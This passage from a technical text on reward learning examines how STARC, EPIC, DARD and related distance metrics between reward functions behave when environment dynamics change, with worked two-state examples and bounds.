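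Changing the reward for an impossible transition does no harm until that transition becomes possible. In the two-room example, one reward gives 81 for choosing stay in room 2 but ending up in room 1, and another gives −79. Their VAL forms are identical under the original dynamics, where this transition is impossible. If the dynamics later change so that one in ten attempts to stay in room 2 ends in room 1, an attempt earns 9 on average under the first reward and −7 under the second.

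### How wrong can a redistributed reward become?

Skalse and colleagues answer this question in Theorem 4.2 of their 2022 paper. For any reward R, any two transition functions τ₁ and τ₂, and any table of target values L(s,a), there is a redistribution of R under τ₁ whose expected reward under τ₂ equals L(s,a) for every state and action whose next-state distribution differs between τ₁ and τ₂.

The proof handles each such state and action separately. The new rewards for the next states must keep the same average under τ₁ and have the target average under τ₂. These conditions are two linear equations, and they always have a common solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

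Under the theorem, redistribution cannot change the expected reward of a state-action pair whose next-state distribution stays the same. But if the distribution changes for all but one action in each state, redistribution can still produce any policy order in the new environment, because shaping can offset the unchanged action's reward. With 32 states and 4 actions, the distribution would change for 96 of the 128 state-action pairs.

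Skalse and colleagues conclude that data that stay the same when reward is redistributed, including demonstrations from optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies, are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a different environment. The problem can arise even when a simulator's dynamics differ only slightly from the real world's. If the new environment also has very different reachable states, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

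Skalse and Abate (2023) reach the same conclusion. A correct model of the demonstrator doesn't help, because none of the three standard models guarantees even the same optimal policies once the transition function or discount factor changes, although a change in the starting distribution alone is harmless.

Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the ambiguity with STARC distances. If redistribution under τ₁ doesn't change the data, the rewards that fit the data can be up to 1 apart, the maximum distance, under any other τ₂. This is true even if τ₁ and τ₂ differ at only one state-action pair. Let Z be a reward that averages 0 under τ₁ and 1 under τ₂ for that pair, and is 0 everywhere else. Then R + kZ and R − kZ are equivalent under τ₁ for every k, but as k grows, their canonical forms under τ₂ point in nearly opposite directions. By the triangle inequality, the true reward must then be about 0.5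 or more from at least one of them. This agrees with the limit of 0.5 that *Quantifying the Sensitivity* gives for a wrong transition function.

These constructions need large rewards if the dynamics change only a little. Suppose a redistribution's highest and lowest values for some action differ by w, and the new dynamics move probability δ from some next states to others. The action's expected reward then changes by at most wδ. For the difference between R₂ and R₁, w = 4, and a is worth 1 more than b, so the policy order stays the same as long as δ is below 1/4.

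*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) gives a more general bound on the performance lost by transferring a learned reward. Several of its terms shrink as the transition functions become more similar. These terms are multiplied by the largest reward and by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 for γ = 0.95. Another term measures the difference between two policies, so similar dynamics alone don't make the bound small.

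If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution alone cannot change them, and Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. However, shaping followed by redistribution can still completely reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose a reward model gives 3 for a and 2 for b in state x, and −5 for a and −6 for b in state y. This is R₁ shaped with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 8, then averaged over next states. In the original environment the action does not affect the next state, so a is better by 1 everywhere, as under R₁. If the environment changes so that a always leads to y, choosing a raises the probability of reaching y from 1/2 to 1. The reward for each action is 8 lower in y than in x, so with a discount factor of 0.5 the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2, and b is now better by 1.

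The task must also fit the restriction that reward doesn't depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that we can always rewrite a decision process to fit it by adding auxiliary states. But the learner may have no data about those states, and then the restriction amounts to an assumption about what the demonstrator wants.

More informative data can remove the ambiguity. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, so a reward that fits them perfectly stays correct in any environment that introduces no new transitions. Demonstrations from several environments also help. R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable at t = 0.5, but at t = 0 a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes action a about 73 per cent of the time under R₁ and 27 per cent under R₂. If an action had three possible next states, two environments would not determine all of its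 rewards, because they supply only two averages.

### Measuring with the new dynamics

Skalse and colleagues don't consider STARC metrics' dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation. When a reward is evaluated in an environment other than the training environment, they recommend using the evaluation environment's transition function. VAL requires only samples from the transition function, not an explicit form of it.

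If the deployment dynamics are known, computing the metric with them answers the objection. At t = 0, the STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 1, as it should be. We have to recompute the whole canonicalization for the new dynamics, including the value function. The result may also reveal a problem that the metric can't fix. If the reward was learned from demonstrations in the old environment, fixing it requires more data.

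Relying on an estimated transition function is riskier. In the two-state example, the distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0 at t = 0.26 and 1 at t = 0.24, so you can't tell from the distance that a reversal is near. At t = 0.26, the canonical form of R₂ is only 4 per cent as large as that of R₁, but dividing by the norm makes them equal. The size of the canonical reward is therefore worth checking before normalizing. If the true t is 0.3, it takes about 340 observations of action a to estimate it with a standard error of 0.025, which is half the margin to the threshold of 0.25.

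The recommendation can't be followed if the deployment dynamics are unknown. An agent can sample transitions from the environment in which it trains, but not from one it has yet to enter. Skalse and colleagues' claim that sampling from the transition function is always possible in reinforcement learning therefore applies only to the training environment.

Wulfe and colleagues make a narrower claim for DARD, which they intend for deployments where the dynamics stay similar to the model's. How similar they must be depends on the rewards being compared. R₂ agrees with R₁ as long as t is above 0.25, but a reward that gives 101 for reaching x after a and −99 for reaching y agrees with R₁ only if t is above 0.495.

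DARD does not remove redistribution among possible successors, which is a partial safeguard if the environment may change. Under the original dynamics, it gives a distance of 0.577 between R₁ and R₂. This is wrong for that environment, but it reflects a difference that could matter in another. DARD offers less protection against newly possible transitions, because it was designed to avoid querying impossible ones. When computed with the new environment's dynamics and transitions, DARD gives the correct distance of 1 between R₁ and R₂ at t = 0, where a has only one possible next state. At t = 0.1 it gives 0.82, although R₁ and R₂ still order policies in exactly opposite ways.

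### Leaving the dynamics out

Gleave and colleagues accept a stricter notion of equivalence so that EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues generalize this approach in an appendix to the STARC paper. They call a pseudometric EPIC-like if its canonicalization is linear, changes a reward only by shaping, and gives two rewards the same representative exactly when they differ by shaping. The normalization and the final measurement work as they do in STARC.

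This family includes EPIC. Another member uses the smallest shaped version of each reward. A third uses VAL without averaging over next states, R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s'), provided that V always comes from the same reference environment.

For each EPIC-like metric d there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R₁‖₂ · d(R₁,R₂),

with the same U for every transition function and starting distribution. The proof needs only the first three steps of the soundness proof for STARC, none of which depends on the dynamics. The guarantee is therefore in units of reward rather than as a share of what policies can achieve.

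For the smallest shaped version under the unweighted L2 norm, with distances from 0 to 2, we can take U = 2/(1 − γ), with no further constant because the canonical reward is never larger than the original. In the two-state example, U is 4, ‖R₁‖₂ is 2, and the distance between R₁ and R₂ is 1.14, so the bound is 4 × 2 × 1.14 ≈ 9.1. But no policy can lose more than 2 under R₁ in any environment, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.25.

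If the dynamics are known, this strictness has no benefit and causes the errors described in earlier sections. If they are unknown, a distance of exactly 0 is a strong guarantee, because the two rewards then order policies the same way under every transition function. A small positive distance guarantees less, because large redistributions can bring rewards with opposite policy orders arbitrarily close together, even in the training environment. A large distance doesn't prove there is a problem, since the pair in Theorem 5 agrees under all dynamics and still has an EPIC distance of 0.74.

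EPIC-like metrics also don't protect against a change in the discount factor. If we shape a reward with γ = 0.9 and then use it with γ = 0.8, a term of 0.1Φ(s') is left over, which can change how policies are ranked.

### The worst case over plausible dynamics

We often know the deployment dynamics only partly. A possible compromise is to choose a set of plausible transition functions and take the largest STARC distance over the set. This is a suggestion, not an established method.

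The largest distance over a set of transition functions is still a pseudometric. For each transition function, the distance from R₁ to R₃ is at most the sum of the distances from R₁ to R₂ and from R₂ to R₃, and replacing each term in that sum with its largest value over the set cannot reduce the sum. The largest distance is zero exactly when two rewards order policies the same way under every transition function in the set. The range-based distance from the section on regret also keeps its guarantee. If its largest value over the set is D, the worst normalized regret over the set lies between D/2 and D.

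In the two-state example, if t lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0, so ignoring the redistribution is safe. If t could be as low as 0.2, the worst distance is 1. The set must also specify what can vary independently. If t can differ between x and y, with each value between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected rewards for a under R₂ can be 1.4 in x and 0.6 in y, and the worst distance with VAL and a random policy rises to about 0.20.

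A practical version could compute VAL in several simulators with different physics and take the largest distance. Physics between those simulated could give a larger distance, so this maximum is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Averaging the distances would depend less on one extreme simulator, but it could hide a rare reversal. If t is below 0.25 in one simulator out of twenty, the average distance between R₁ and R₂ is only 0.05.

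The set can't simply include all transition functions. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y, whatever the action, and a learned reward is the same except that it subtracts 0.01 for action a. In an environment where a leads to x with probability 0.505 and b with probability 0.5, a is better than b by 0.005 under the true reward and worse by 0.005 under the learned reward. The STARC distance is 1, but always choosing the wrong action loses only 0.01 of true reward in total. Including such environments therefore makes the worst-case distance large even for a nearly perfect model. The EPIC distance under uniform coverage is 0.005. When nothing is known about the dynamics, a bound in units of reward is therefore more useful than one relative to the range of policy values, provided the rewards are of moderate size.
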